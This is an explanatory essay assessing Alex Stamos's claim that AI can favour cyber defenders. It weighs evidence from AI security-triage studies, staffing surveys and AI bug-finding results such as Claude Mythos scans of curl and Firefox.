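# Alex Stamos's argument that AI can tilt cybersecurity toward defenders

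## Who is Alex Stamos, and what does he argue?

Alex Stamos (born 1979) is an American computer security executive who ran security at Yahoo and Facebook and teaches at Stanford University. Since 2023 he has argued that artificial intelligence can supply the skilled labor that defenders of computer systems lack and remove software flaws before attackers exploit them. He first set out the argument in full in *Considering DHS’ and CISA’s Role in Securing Artificial Intelligence* (2023), his written testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. At the time, he thought defenders might be ahead. By 2026 he expected attackers to have the advantage for several years, though he still thought the problems could be fixed.

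### Career and commercial interests

Stamos co-founded the security consulting firm iSEC Partners in 2004, became Yahoo's chief security officer in 2014 and moved to the same job at Facebook in 2015. He left Yahoo after a dispute over the chief executive's decision to obey a classified US government demand to scan customers' email. He left Facebook after a dispute with management over how to deal with Russian disinformation on the platform around the 2016 presidential election. In 2019 he founded the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied abuse on social media.

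Two years later he went back to consulting. His partner was Chris Krebs, the first director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal body that helps companies and civilian agencies protect their networks. Their firm, Krebs Stamos Group, advised major corporations. It had 18 employees before it laid off six in May 2023, according to The Record's *SentinelOne to acquire cybersecurity consulting firm Krebs Stamos Group*. When the security company SentinelOne bought the firm that November, Stamos stepped down as director of the Observatory but kept teaching.

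SentinelOne sells software that monitors laptops, servers and cloud systems for attacks and tries to stop them. Stamos joined as chief trust officer in a deal that SentinelOne (2023) announced on November 9, when it had over 11,000 customers. In August 2024 he became its chief information security officer, the executive responsible for the company's own defenses. SentinelOne (2024) called itself the world's leading "autonomous AI-powered cybersecurity platform" when it announced the appointment.

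Stamos next joined Corridor, a startup that had five employees in August 2025 and sells a tool that checks code for security flaws. Later versions of the tool check code as programmers, or AI systems working for them, write it. Corridor's founders, Jack Cable and Ashwin Ramaswami, are former CISA employees whom Stamos met when they were Stanford students. He joined as chief security officer and invested his own money in the company's first funding round, which raised $5.4 million, according to Axios' *Corridor raises $5.4M, hires Alex Stamos as security leader*. In October 2025, a conference biography, GovWare's *Alex Stamos*, still listed him as an adviser to SentinelOne's chief executive. By March 2026 he was Corridor's chief product officer, according to a company press release that Fortune (2026) published.

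On September 29, 2026, Stamos announced that he was joining Cognition as chief information security officer. Cognition sells Devin, an AI agent that writes software. An AI agent is a system that uses tools to carry out tasks of many steps with little human direction. Cognition's *More Devins in More Places* (2026) put the company's annualized revenue at $492 million in May. Besides protecting the company, Stamos will help it release security products, and Constantin (2026), in *‘Patch Tuesday will lead to Ransom Wednesday’*, mentions tools that would rewrite old corporate software in modern form. A month after he arrived, Corridor's founders announced that Cognition was buying their company, according to trade reports collected on the job site Simplify's page *Corridor Security*. Cognition did not disclose the price. Corridor's hiring page, *Join Our Team*, shows that Cognition's president,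 Russell Kaplan, was already a backer of Corridor alongside Stamos.

So each of his last three employers earns more if customers believe AI is the way to defend against attacks. His statements sometimes reflect that interest. In his 2023 testimony, Stamos complained about the price of Microsoft's licenses and, in a footnote, pointed readers to SentinelOne's AI assistant, Purple AI. SecurityWeek's *Alex Stamos Named CISO at SentinelOne* notes that Microsoft competes with SentinelOne. His later pessimism doesn't prove he is independent, since frightened customers also buy security software. But he walked out of Yahoo and Facebook, so he is probably not just repeating the company line. His interests don't show whether he is right, but they are a reason to check what he and his employers say about AI defense against evidence from people who don't sell it.

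### How an attack and a defense proceed

Suppose a company runs a mail server whose software never checks the length of an attachment's file name. An attacker could send a file name long enough to overwrite part of the server's memory, with bytes chosen to make the server run the attacker's commands. A software flaw that an attacker could use in this way is called a vulnerability, and the code that builds the malicious message is called an exploit. Memory-safe languages, such as Rust, are designed to prevent this kind of mistake, but much older software is written in languages that permit it.

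Once the maker of the mail program learns of the mistake, it can release a patch, a change to the software that adds the missing check. The patch doesn't protect the company until somebody notices the announcement, tests that the new version doesn't break anything, and installs it, which means restarting a server that the whole staff depends on. In the meantime, attackers can learn from the announcement roughly where to look for the flaw.

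Getting into the mail server is only one stage of an attack. Security people call the full sequence the kill chain, a term borrowed from the military. Stamos went through it step by step in a KQED radio interview, *Anthropic’s New AI Mythos Is a Cybersecurity Game-Changer* (2026). In the mail server example, the attackers first scout the company and learn which mail program it uses. They find the flaw, turn it into an exploit, and deliver the exploit in a message. They now control the server, and they set up a hidden channel for sending it commands. From there they explore the company's network and move to other machines until they reach something valuable. Finally, they steal the data, shut systems down, or encrypt the files and demand a ransom.

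Each of those steps can leave traces. The mail server might record that at 3 a.m. the mail program, which normally only moves messages, opened a command line and connected to an unfamiliar address abroad. These records are called telemetry, and a large company's computers produce enormous amounts of it. Security software searches the telemetry for suspicious patterns and raises an alert when it finds one. The alert goes to the security operations center (SOC), the team and tools the organization uses to watch its systems for attacks and respond to them.

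An analyst there must then decide whether the alert is real, whether it matters and whether to close it, a job called triage. If an administrator was running a maintenance script at 3 a.m., for example, the alert is a false positive. If the alert is real, the analyst has to cut the server off before the intruders get to the next machine. The company can therefore stop an attack either by closing the hole before anyone comes through or by catching the intruder inside, which requires somebody awake who understands what the records mean.

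Attackers and defenders both use AI, and it matters a good deal which kind of model each side can use. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Customers usually reach it through its developer's servers, so a criminal who uses one leaves logs that the police can obtain. Anybody can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, where the developer can't see what they do with it. In the April 2026 interview with KQED, Stamos said that open-weight models were six to twelve months behind the best American ones and that things would get much more dangerous once they caught up.

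### The argument in three claims

Put together from his testimony, interviews and articles, Stamos's argument comes to this:

1. AI can do security work for which there are too few people.
2. AI can find flaws in existing code and keep programmers from adding new ones.
3. Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends on timing, access and cost.

At the company with the mail server, AI labor would mean that a machine reads the 3 a.m. telemetry and wakes a human only when an alert looks real. With AI bug finding, the maker of the mail program would find the missing length check itself, ideally before releasing the program.

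Neither ability inherently favors defenders. A model that finds the missing check is equally useful to an attacker, and an agent that can search a network for intruders can presumably also search it for data worth stealing. The argument therefore depends heavily on the third claim, which concerns timing, access and cost. Timing determines whether the company installs the patch before an exploit arrives. Access matters because a developer may let only some organizations use its strongest model. In April 2026, Anthropic was offering Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding vulnerabilities, to about 40 technology companies. On cost, Constantin reports that Stamos wrote in September 2026 that a public school district or a small community bank has no chance of affording the models that find serious bugs.

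Read this way, the argument is conditional. Someone could accept that AI does everything Stamos describes and still expect attackers to win for years, which was close to his own view by 2026.

### The 2023 testimony

On December 12, 2023, the House Homeland Security Committee's Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection held a hearing on what the Department of Homeland Security and its agency CISA should do about AI. Six weeks earlier, President Biden had signed an executive order that gave both new duties involving AI. Stamos appeared as chief trust officer of SentinelOne, where he had worked for about a month.

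Stamos began by describing the bleak state of security in general. He wrote that professional extortion gangs were the baseline risk for every American company and regularly demanded $40 million to $60 million. When a victim tried to bargain, the gangs texted its employees, wrote to its customers, or threatened to bring in the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates public companies. He thought the Commission's new disclosure rules had made that last threat possible. Many companies still ran an old Microsoft network design whose weaknesses attackers knew well, and found the modern replacement too expensive. Lawyers slowed everything down; in one breach he worked on, four law firms sat in on every call. He also knew two well-qualified people who had passed up promotion to chief information security officer because of the personal risk.

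All this left him "quite pessimistic about the current state of cybersecurity in the United States." Yet he expected AI to change the basic roles of security staff within a few years, and he called that "mostly a good thing." He thought one of the major causes of the trouble was that far more organizations needed qualified security people than could find them. He hoped AI would help close that gap while leaving well-paid jobs for the humans who supervised it.

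Stamos was optimistic that AI could address one cause of the trouble he described, though a large one. It would not solve the problems of disclosure rules, Microsoft's prices or four law firms on a call, and he did not say it would. Even the two refused promotions he mentioned illustrate a shortage of leaders willing to take the blame, while the work he wanted to give to machines is mostly that of night-shift analysts.

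He listed five ways defenders could use AI. AI agents could sort the telemetry of a huge network, and they could run the SOC around the clock while humans double-checked their decisions. AI could explain in plain English what an unknown program does, a job that otherwise takes a rare specialist. It could respond to attacks in ways no human had planned for, which he admitted was "a scary idea" but probably necessary. It could also warn programmers about insecure code as they typed, which he considered much cheaper than patching bugs later.

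The list of uses for attackers was nearly as long. They could use AI to break into exposed systems faster after news of a flaw, or to create exploits by analyzing finished programs. AI might also let malware move through a network without outside instructions. Criminals were already using language models to write better scam messages and ransom demands.

Stamos wrote that defenders "may currently have an advantage" because security vendors had spent a decade on defensive AI, but that attackers would not need long to catch up. He offered no measurements for either claim, and the vendors' years of investment show effort more than results. Both claims are best read as the impressions of an experienced practitioner who worked for one of those vendors.

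Stamos based his advice to Congress on his expectation that attackers would get AI regardless of the law. "The AI genie is out of the bottle," he wrote, and he thought it a mistake to treat a handful of large American companies as chokepoints for controlling the technology. Above all, he argued, new rules should not get in the way of defenders.

### How his emphasis moved, 2023 to 2026

- December 2023: Defenders may be ahead for now, and AI's effect on security work is mostly good.
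- August 2025: On joining Corridor, Stamos told Axios that AI was opening an enormous gap between how people write code and how they secure it. Of the new programmers who rely on AI he said, "These people have no idea how the software works."
- March 2026: The coming period will be "pretty insane, at least two to three years," he said at the RSA security conference, as quoted by Otto (2026), in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*.
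- April 2026: AI can write patches as well as find flaws, he told KQED, and the industry is in a race to fix vulnerabilities before adversaries exploit them.
- June 2026: He signed an open letter against a ban on Anthropic's Fable 5 model.
- September 2026: AI's safety and security problems are real, "but they can be fixed," he wrote on joining Cognition. Constantin reports that he now called the core of the problem economic as well as technological.
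- November 2026: He is not pessimistic about the long run but expects a dark age while people adapt, according to Le Fil IA's *L'IA a bouleversé la cybersécurité* (2026), a machine-written French summary of his interview on The Verge's podcast Decoder. Later that month he was the guest on an episode about the "cybersecurity crisis," Search Engine's *Should I take my money out of the bank?* (2026).

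## Can AI make up for the shortage of security staff?

Stamos's claim that AI can do the work for which there are too few people rests on four statements in his 2023 testimony:

1. Far more organizations need qualified security people than can find them.
2. Security products collect huge amounts of telemetry, but a typical IT team can't understand it.
3. AI can supply the missing skill, in plain English and around the clock.
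4. People will keep plenty of well-paid jobs supervising the AI.

He stated the shortage as a fact and the good jobs as a hope.

Stamos wanted AI to sort telemetry, run the security operations center around the clock, explain suspicious programs and respond to attacks. Explaining a program used to take a specialist with a disassembler, a tool that turns a finished program back into readable instructions, and he wrote that only the richest security teams can employ such a person full time. Existing automated response tools follow rules that people write in advance, such as "if a laptop contacts this address, disconnect it." Stamos called these rules fragile and thought AI could react to attacks that nobody had written a rule for.

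Some of these uses require much more trust than others. If AI explains a program badly, an analyst probably wastes an hour. If it closes an alert about a real threat, that alert may never get another look. If it disconnects the mail server by mistake, the whole company loses its email.

### Purple AI, from question to verdict

SentinelOne's Purple AI, the assistant Stamos mentioned in his testimony, became generally available in April 2024, according to SentinelOne's *IDC MarketScape for XDR*. In Stamos's example of how such an assistant works, an analyst wants to know which computers "spoke to our secure network in the last eight hours." Without AI, the analyst has to write a filter in exact syntax, starting with `ip.addr in {10.10.0.0 .. 10.10.0.254` and continuing with a second range of addresses.

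With the 2024 version of Purple AI, which McDowell (2024), in *SentinelOne Purple AI Updates*, describes, the search would go roughly as follows:

1. The analyst types the question in ordinary English.
2. Purple AI translates it into a structured query.
3. The platform runs the query on the stored telemetry and returns the matching records.
4. Purple AI summarizes the records and suggests what to ask or do next, perhaps whether any of those computers also contacted an unfamiliar address abroad.
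5. The analyst accepts or rejects the suggestion.

The translation is harder than it looks. The search Stamos printed contains two address ranges and no time limit, so the AI has to identify which addresses belong to this company's "secure network" and add the eight-hour limit itself. If it omits the second range, it returns an incomplete list that looks complete. An analyst who reads the query language might notice the error, but the IT generalist whom Stamos wants to help probably won't.

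SentinelOne was already calling Purple AI an autonomous analyst in May 2024, though a person still approved its recommendations, at least until they told it to trust recommendations of that type. The bigger change came in June 2026, when the company opened self-starting investigations to all customers. According to SiliconANGLE's *SentinelOne turns Purple AI loose to investigate threats on its own* (2026), Purple AI starts investigating when an event crosses a threshold the customer has set, without anyone asking it a question. It gathers the evidence, works out how the attack unfolded and reaches a verdict, with a record of its evidence for people to audit. Depending on the settings, it then suggests a response or carries one out. This is close to the AI-run SOC of the 2023 testimony. Purple AI runs on a mixture of Anthropic's, OpenAI's and SentinelOne's own models.

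### What AI triage saves and what it misses

Alert triage is tempting to automate because it takes so much staff time. Suppose a company gets 1,000 alerts a day and each takes an analyst 10 minutes to review. Reviewing them all takes about 167 hours, or 21 analysts working eight-hour shifts. If AI closes 900 of them, the remaining 100 take about 17 hours, or about two analysts.

Suppose that five of the 1,000 alerts are real and that the AI wrongly closes 5% of real alerts. On average it then misses one every four days. Few companies have the 21 analysts needed to read every alert. A team of ten would read 480 and leave 520 unread. If they picked alerts at random, they would leave between two and three real ones unread every day. Real teams do better because they start with the alerts that look worst. Still, the fair comparison for AI is an overworked team, which also misses many real alerts.

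The example depends heavily on the assumed 5% rate. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, measured the rate on 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack scenario, 225 of which came from the attack. They gave an AI agent one alert at a time and let it search the surrounding telemetry. Using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, they tried five common ways of organizing the agent's reasoning. Even the best wrongly closed 40.4% of the attack alerts. In the made-up company, that would mean two missed alerts a day.

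The agents often treated an empty search as a sign that an alert was harmless. Agents using one of the five methods closed 98.6% of attack alerts when their searches found no records, compared with 30.3% when they found some. But a search can come back empty because the agent looked in the wrong place, as it would with the forgotten address range. Asking the agents to review their own work made the results worse. In one method, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong.

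Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that splits the job. One agent gathers evidence and commits to a decision, another argues against that decision without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a judge requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it to a human. With the same model, this system missed only 3.1% of attack alerts. Based on its published rates, it sent humans only about a dozen of the 1,022 harmless alerts. A small open-weight model did nearly as well in the same system.

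So 5% is achievable, at least on this test, but the test was easy in an important respect. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two rules that fire when a web server returns errors, and neither rule fired on anything harmless in the sample. A one-line filter that flagged every alert from these two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false positives. The experiment is good evidence of how AI investigations go wrong, but much weaker evidence of whether AI would catch an intruder who sets off only one ambiguous alert.

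### Do analysts work better with AI?

SentinelOne's preferred evidence is an April 2025 report by the market research firm IDC. According to SentinelOne (2025), the report found that Purple AI customers identified threats 63% faster, fixed them 55% faster, and became 60% less likely to suffer a breach. The report also gives a 338% return on investment over three years, which on the usual definition means $4.38 of benefit for every dollar spent.

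These figures deserve little weight. SentinelOne's data sheet, *Purple AI*, credits IDC but gives no sample size, comparison group or source of funding. According to SentinelOne's *Beyond the Buzz* (2025), the findings draw on SentinelOne's customers, and an IDC vice president presented them alongside a SentinelOne product manager. Customers can time how fast they work, but breaches are too rare for them to measure the likelihood of one directly, so the 60% must be some kind of estimate. The figures also predate the self-starting investigations, so they can't show how well those work.

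Microsoft has published better evidence about its own product, Security Copilot. The company's researchers gave the assistant to a random half of their subjects and had everyone investigate the same two simulated attacks (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024, *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*). Among 147 professionals, those with the assistant were 7% more accurate overall and 23% faster at equal accuracy. Among 149 novices, those with the assistant were 35% more accurate.

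That difference supports Stamos, who wanted AI to help ordinary IT workers most of all. The novices also did 34% better on questions about what the attackers' scripts did, a task close to his example of explaining unknown programs. With the assistant, professionals were not significantly more accurate at choosing a response, and they took 26% longer. The researchers blamed the slowdown on the assistant's loading time of 20 seconds or more, which matters a lot on a short task.

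However, the tasks suited the product, and the professionals had to work without their usual tools. The novices were also poor judges of the benefit. They thought the assistant had saved them 38 minutes, but the group without it took only five minutes longer, in part because many in that group gave up. Surveys in which analysts estimate their own time savings are therefore weak evidence of the actual savings.

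In a second Microsoft trial, which was closer to real triage, 167 professional analysts sorted emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious (Bono, 2025, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*). An AI agent had already judged each email. If the agent made no mistakes, analysts who checked only the emails it called malicious would find 6.5 times as many real threats per minute as analysts working without the agent. With an agent that is right about 80% of the time, and a queue with more malicious emails, the figure falls to 3.1. Most of the gain came from skipping the emails that the agent had judged harmless.

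People without AI missed 21% of the malicious emails, and more than half of the emails they flagged were harmless. If the analysts in the made-up company missed the same share of real alerts, they would miss about one a day even if they had time to read every alert.

The most worrying result came from malicious emails that Bono planted with a false "not malicious" verdict from the agent. Analysts who saw the verdict missed 46% of these emails, compared with 17% for analysts without AI. When the agent wrongly labeled an email malicious, seeing its verdict made no significant difference.

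Bono concluded that analysts should skip the emails the agent considers harmless, since checking them takes time and catches little. That is a reasonable way to run a phishing queue, but Stamos had promised that humans would double-check the AI's decisions. This trial suggests they are bad at the most important part of that, which is catching malicious emails the agent has marked harmless.

Microsoft (2026) now advertises that "independent" randomized studies found a 77% gain in accuracy. The figure matches Bono's trial, which is designed well enough to take seriously but isn't independent, because a Microsoft employee ran it on a Microsoft product.

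*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a field study by researchers with no product to sell. Two doctoral students worked as analysts in a large American university's security operations center for about 14 months and built an AI companion for their colleagues. It looks up the evidence behind an alert and drafts the report, but a human makes the decision. Six analysts used it on 108 alerts. They reused at least part of its draft in 91% of cases but agreed with its verdict in only 67%. The researchers estimate that the heaviest users saved 30–50% of their time. However, they compared measured times with the analysts' own estimates of how long the manual work took, and the analysts chose which alerts to give the tool.

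In fifteen of the disagreements, the companion was unsure about an alert involving a tunnel, a service that makes a computer reachable from the internet, and the analyst closed the alert as harmless. The analysts knew that students at this university set up such tunnels all the time, but none of the AI's tools could provide that information. Presumably someone could write it down for the AI, but a company has many such facts, and people tend to notice each one only after it causes a false positive.

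The controlled trials and the field study support the modest version of Stamos's argument, that AI lets a security team do considerably more, but they don't yet justify leaving the night shift to AI alone.

### A shortage of people, or of money?

All this assumes that organizations want more security staff and can't find them. Nobody knows how large the shortage is. Ross (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Entry-Level Cybersecurity Jobs*, found worldwide estimates ranging from 2.8 million to 4.8 million unfilled positions. ISC2, an association that certifies security professionals, left its own estimate out of its 2025 survey report, *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities*. The 16,029 respondents now considered a lack of skills a bigger problem than a lack of staff.

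In the same survey, 33% said their organizations lacked the budget to staff their teams adequately. According to ASIS International, lack of money had already replaced lack of talent as the usual explanation for shortages a year earlier. In the United States, CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) counted 235,786 job postings in nine months, 26.4% fewer than in the same months of 2025. Coker (2026), in *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low*, notes an especially large drop for leaders such as chief information security officers, whom Stamos had found hard to hire in 2023. Postings count the jobs employers advertise, so the fall could reflect tight budgets or less need for staff as easily as an end to the shortage.

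Employers struggle mainly to find experienced people. SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) reports a survey of 947 managers and recruiters, in which 27% named jobs requiring 15 or more years of experience as the hardest to fill and only 4% named entry-level jobs. SANS sells security training and ISC2 sells certifications, so both benefit from the idea that skills are the problem. But employers' own demands are consistent with the survey. ISC2 (2025) found that more than a third of hiring managers wanted advanced certifications even from entry-level and junior hires. One of those certifications, the CISSP, normally requires five years of work experience.

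This weakens Stamos's first premise, but his conclusion can still hold. An organization that can't afford an analyst has as much use for AI labor as one that can't find an analyst, provided the AI is cheaper. It may well be, because the university's companion ran on a small open-weight model on a single machine inside the SOC. AI could also help indirectly with skills by taking over some triage, which takes up much of analysts' time. In the SANS survey, 60% named lack of time due to workload as the greatest barrier to training. But AI can't do much about employers who refuse to hire beginners, and it may make them more likely to refuse.

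### Where would the supervisors come from?

Stamos promised "plenty of high-paying jobs for humans supervising AI agents." Later in the same testimony he imagined "small groups of experienced people" overseeing agents that do all the hands-on work. Both can be true if many more organizations end up with such a group. But many experienced people learned the job by reading alerts, and if agents do that work, new staff will need another way to gain experience.

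The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Former manual operators can supervise an automated system well because they know the work, but the next generation of supervisors will never have done it. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) applies her point to security and warns of newcomers who can operate powerful agents but can't tell what has gone wrong when the agents fail.

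Most of the analysts in the university study were students learning the trade. The SOC's managers let only the more experienced ones, who had spent at least six months there, use the AI companion, because they were less likely to overlook its errors. If the companion had handled the easy alerts from their first day, it's not obvious how those analysts would have become good enough to check it.

Early figures suggest fewer junior jobs, though AI may not be the main reason. Only 16% of organizations in the SANS survey said AI had reduced their headcount. Where roles had changed, SOC and security analysts were cut most often, at 32%. Across the G7 countries, jobs with senior titles grew by 65% while junior ones grew by 5.9%, according to SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026). That growth is hard to reconcile with the fall in American postings, so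 the gap between senior and junior jobs is more informative than either number. ISC2 (2026) surveyed 856 security workers who use AI and found that 56% thought it had reduced the need for entry-level staff and 53% thought it was creating new entry-level openings.

Employers could train supervisors deliberately. SANS recommends mentorships and job rotations, and a SOC could have beginners practice on old alerts whose outcome it already knows. But training costs money, and trainees may leave for a competitor afterward, so each employer has a reason to hire experienced supervisors and let other employers train them.

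### Can people supervise at machine speed?

Some security executives think human supervision is already disappearing. At the RSA conference in March 2026, Francis deSouza, who runs security products at Google Cloud, said that having a person approve many defensive steps is "too slow when you have an agentic attack," meaning an attack by AI agents. Vodafone's security chief, Emma Smith, also doubted that human supervision could last in large operations, according to IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026). DeSouza has products to sell, but the timing supports his argument. If an intruder's software reaches the next computer in two minutes, an analyst who takes ten minutes to review an alert is too late.

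*Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), by MalwareTech, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, argues that defenders don't need AI to stop even very fast attacks. WannaCry spread by itself through huge numbers of computers years before today's AI. This is a good reason to distrust the sales pitch for AI defenses. A company that installs its patches and isolates its important servers has less need to respond quickly. But fast attacks remain a problem for companies that don't manage this, and Stamos thinks there are many.

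A person can supervise the AI without approving every step. According to SentinelOne's data sheet, Purple AI acts only within policies that the customer approved in advance, or with explicit authorization. A company might let the AI disconnect any employee's laptop at 3 a.m., since a mistake would disrupt only one person's morning, but require a phone call before it does anything to the mail server. People then make the decisions beforehand, and the AI can act at full speed within those limits. This seems to me the most workable reading of Stamos's proposal, though it fits poorly with his hope that AI would respond in ways nobody had foreseen.

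Limits on what the AI may do don't catch the alerts it wrongly closes, so someone has to look for those. In the made-up company, the AI closes 900 alerts a day and misses a real attack every four days. Rechecking a random tenth of the closed alerts would take analysts 15 hours a day, nearly doubling their workload, and would include a missed attack about once every 40 days. If the analysts can see the AI's verdict and are as trusting as Bono's subjects, they will overlook almost half of those attacks. Hiding the verdict would help, but it would probably help more to have a second AI challenge every closure, as in the system that Tsegai and colleagues built, and have analysts review only the cases where the two disagree.

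## Can AI find and fix software flaws before attackers use them?

In 2023 Stamos wrote that warning programmers about a flaw as they type costs much less than patching it later. If a tool points out the mail server's missing length check while the programmer is still writing that code, the fix takes one line. If nobody notices until after the release, the maker has to publish a patch and every customer has to install it.

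Preventing new flaws does not remove those in software already in use, so Stamos's argument also depends on AI finding existing flaws and getting them fixed. Evidence from 2026 strongly supports AI's ability to find them, but there is much weaker evidence that it can get them fixed.

### Preventing flaws in new code

Corridor, where Stamos worked before Cognition, sells this kind of prevention. According to Corridor (2026), its product gives a coding agent security guidance while the agent works, then comments on the finished change during the team's review. Axios reported when Stamos joined that it also sorts bug reports from outside researchers.

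Guidance matters most for flaws that depend on a company's own rules. Suppose an agent writes a page that shows an invoice to any customer who is logged in. The code runs properly and has no obvious mistake, but it is flawed because the company wants customers to see only their own invoices, and a model can't enforce a rule that nobody has given it. In *The AI bugpocalypse is here. Now what?*, a conference talk, Corridor's chief executive says its customers increasingly run into flaws that depend on context (Cable, 2026). Corridor's evidence that its guidance works is thin, because its press release quotes satisfied customers but gives no count of flaws prevented.

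There is better evidence that the problem exists. When Stamos warned in 2025 that people were shipping code they didn't understand, Axios cited a new test of more than 100 language models by the security company Veracode. In nearly half of the programming tasks they completed, the models wrote code with known security vulnerabilities. Without a figure for human programmers on the same tasks, we can't tell whether AI writes less secure code than people do. But the result suggests that a beginner who accepts whatever the model writes will often ship a flaw.

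A year later, Cable said the rate was roughly 20–40% for even the best models on BaxBench, a set of server programming tasks from researchers at ETH Zurich and UC Berkeley. The tasks differ from Veracode's, so the lower rate doesn't show that models improved. BaxBench also varies how much the prompt mentions security. Comparing those conditions would test Corridor's idea fairly directly, but Cable gave only one range.

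Cable also predicted that within six to twelve months, AI rather than people would review most of the code companies ship. If he is right, the gap Stamos complained about will widen, because even experienced programmers won't have read much of the code. Whether that is dangerous depends on how good the AI reviewer is and whether it makes the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code.

Cable and Ramaswami (2026), in *Corridor is Joining Cognition*, say their team will now work on Devin Security, Cognition's tool for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. According to Cognition's *Devin Security* (2026), the tool searches a customer's code with Claude Mythos and other frontier models, ranks the flaws by how much damage they could do in that customer's systems, writes fixes, and tests them on running copies of the software. Cognition sells both the agent that writes the code and the tool that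 checks it. This is convenient, but a careful customer might want another company to check the code too.

### Finding flaws in old code

"LLMs have now bypassed human capability for bug finding," Stamos said in April 2026 in an NPR story, *How AI is getting better at finding security holes* (Michigan Public, 2026). He dated the change to Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

Stamos's favorite example, which he described to KQED, is a 23-year-old flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs every Android phone and billions of other devices. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, found it with an Opus model that anyone could use. Hundreds of engineers had looked at the code, and Stamos thinks American, Chinese and Russian government hackers probably had too. He concluded that all of them had missed the flaw. The engineers evidently did, but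 government hackers may have known about it, because a spy agency that found such a flaw would have kept it secret.

Claude Mythos Preview turned these isolated successes into something closer to mass production. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a simple procedure:

1. The model ranks a project's files by how likely each one is to contain a flaw.
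2. Many copies of the model work in parallel, each on a different file. They read the code, run the program to check their suspicions, and write reports.
3. Another copy reads each report and judges whether the flaw is real and matters.

A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000. They turned up a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings.

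Most of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues describe are memory errors, like the missing length check. They chose these partly because a standard tool can confirm them automatically, by detecting when a program accesses memory it shouldn't. An earlier model had reported 112 bugs in the Firefox browser, and every one was real. No such tool can confirm the invoice flaw, so this record probably makes AI look more reliable than it is on flaws that depend on a company's rules.

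Anthropic gave about 50 companies and organizations early access to Mythos Preview under the name Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May, the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older model two versions earlier. Mozilla's number is more convincing because it counts flaws that Mozilla thought worth fixing.

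### What happened at curl

The best public record of AI bug finding comes from curl, a free program for moving data across the internet that has an estimated 30 billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes how the bug reports turn out, whether or not the results are favorable to AI companies.

In 2025 the project received 185 security reports, and fewer than 5% described real security problems. Stenberg was convinced that AI had produced the bogus ones, and he stopped paying rewards for reports. The reports then improved sharply, and in early 2026 about one in ten described a vulnerability. Most of the others described real bugs without security consequences. In three months the team fixed more vulnerabilities than in either of the two previous years.

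A Mythos report on curl in May listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, the curl team agreed with one, of low severity. Three were false positives and one was an ordinary bug (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). The report also described about twenty other bugs, nearly all of them real. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing," but he didn't think AI bug finding in general was hype. Other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl, and he considered them far better than any older kind of code analyzer.

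Curl had more flaws than the short list suggested. A later release fixed 18 vulnerabilities found since the Mythos scan, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026). The security company Aisle used its own AI system to find the 25-year-old flaw, which was already in the code when Mythos scanned it. In September an Anthropic researcher using the company's new scanning service reported one of curl's worst flaws in years. The curl team rushed out a release in October that fixed it and 21 others, as Stenberg had announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026).

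In November the same service sent curl 45 vulnerability reports at once. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs at all, and one suggested a patch that would have created the vulnerability it described. By then the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026.

Curl is one of the most heavily tested programs of its kind, so a project that has never used these tools can expect a longer list of flaws. Each scan leaves flaws for the next one to find, which is discouraging for defenders because an attacker needs only one that their scans have missed.

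### How many of the findings are false?

Published false positive rates vary widely. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks found 75 bugs in its products with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, compared with its usual five to ten a month. About 30% of what the models reported was false, but that rate fell as the company taught the model about its systems. In Anthropic's May results, outside security firms and Anthropic itself judged 9.4% of the 1,752 serious findings they checked to be false. At curl that same month, three out of five findings were false.

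Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a false positive. Of the 45 reports that curl received in November, four described no real problem, which gives a false positive rate of 9%. Under a stricter standard that also counts reports of real problems that aren't vulnerabilities, 40 were false positives and the rate is 89%. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) uses a generous standard, counting a finding as a true positive even if somebody had already reported it or the software's maintainers don't intend to fix it.

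Severity ratings have a similar problem. Contractors hired by Anthropic agreed exactly with Claude's rating in 89% of 198 reports, but maintainers often rated flaws lower. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Maintainers know better than a contractor whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, but they are also overworked and have some reason to rate flaws down. Stenberg says that curl has raised its bar for calling something a vulnerability.

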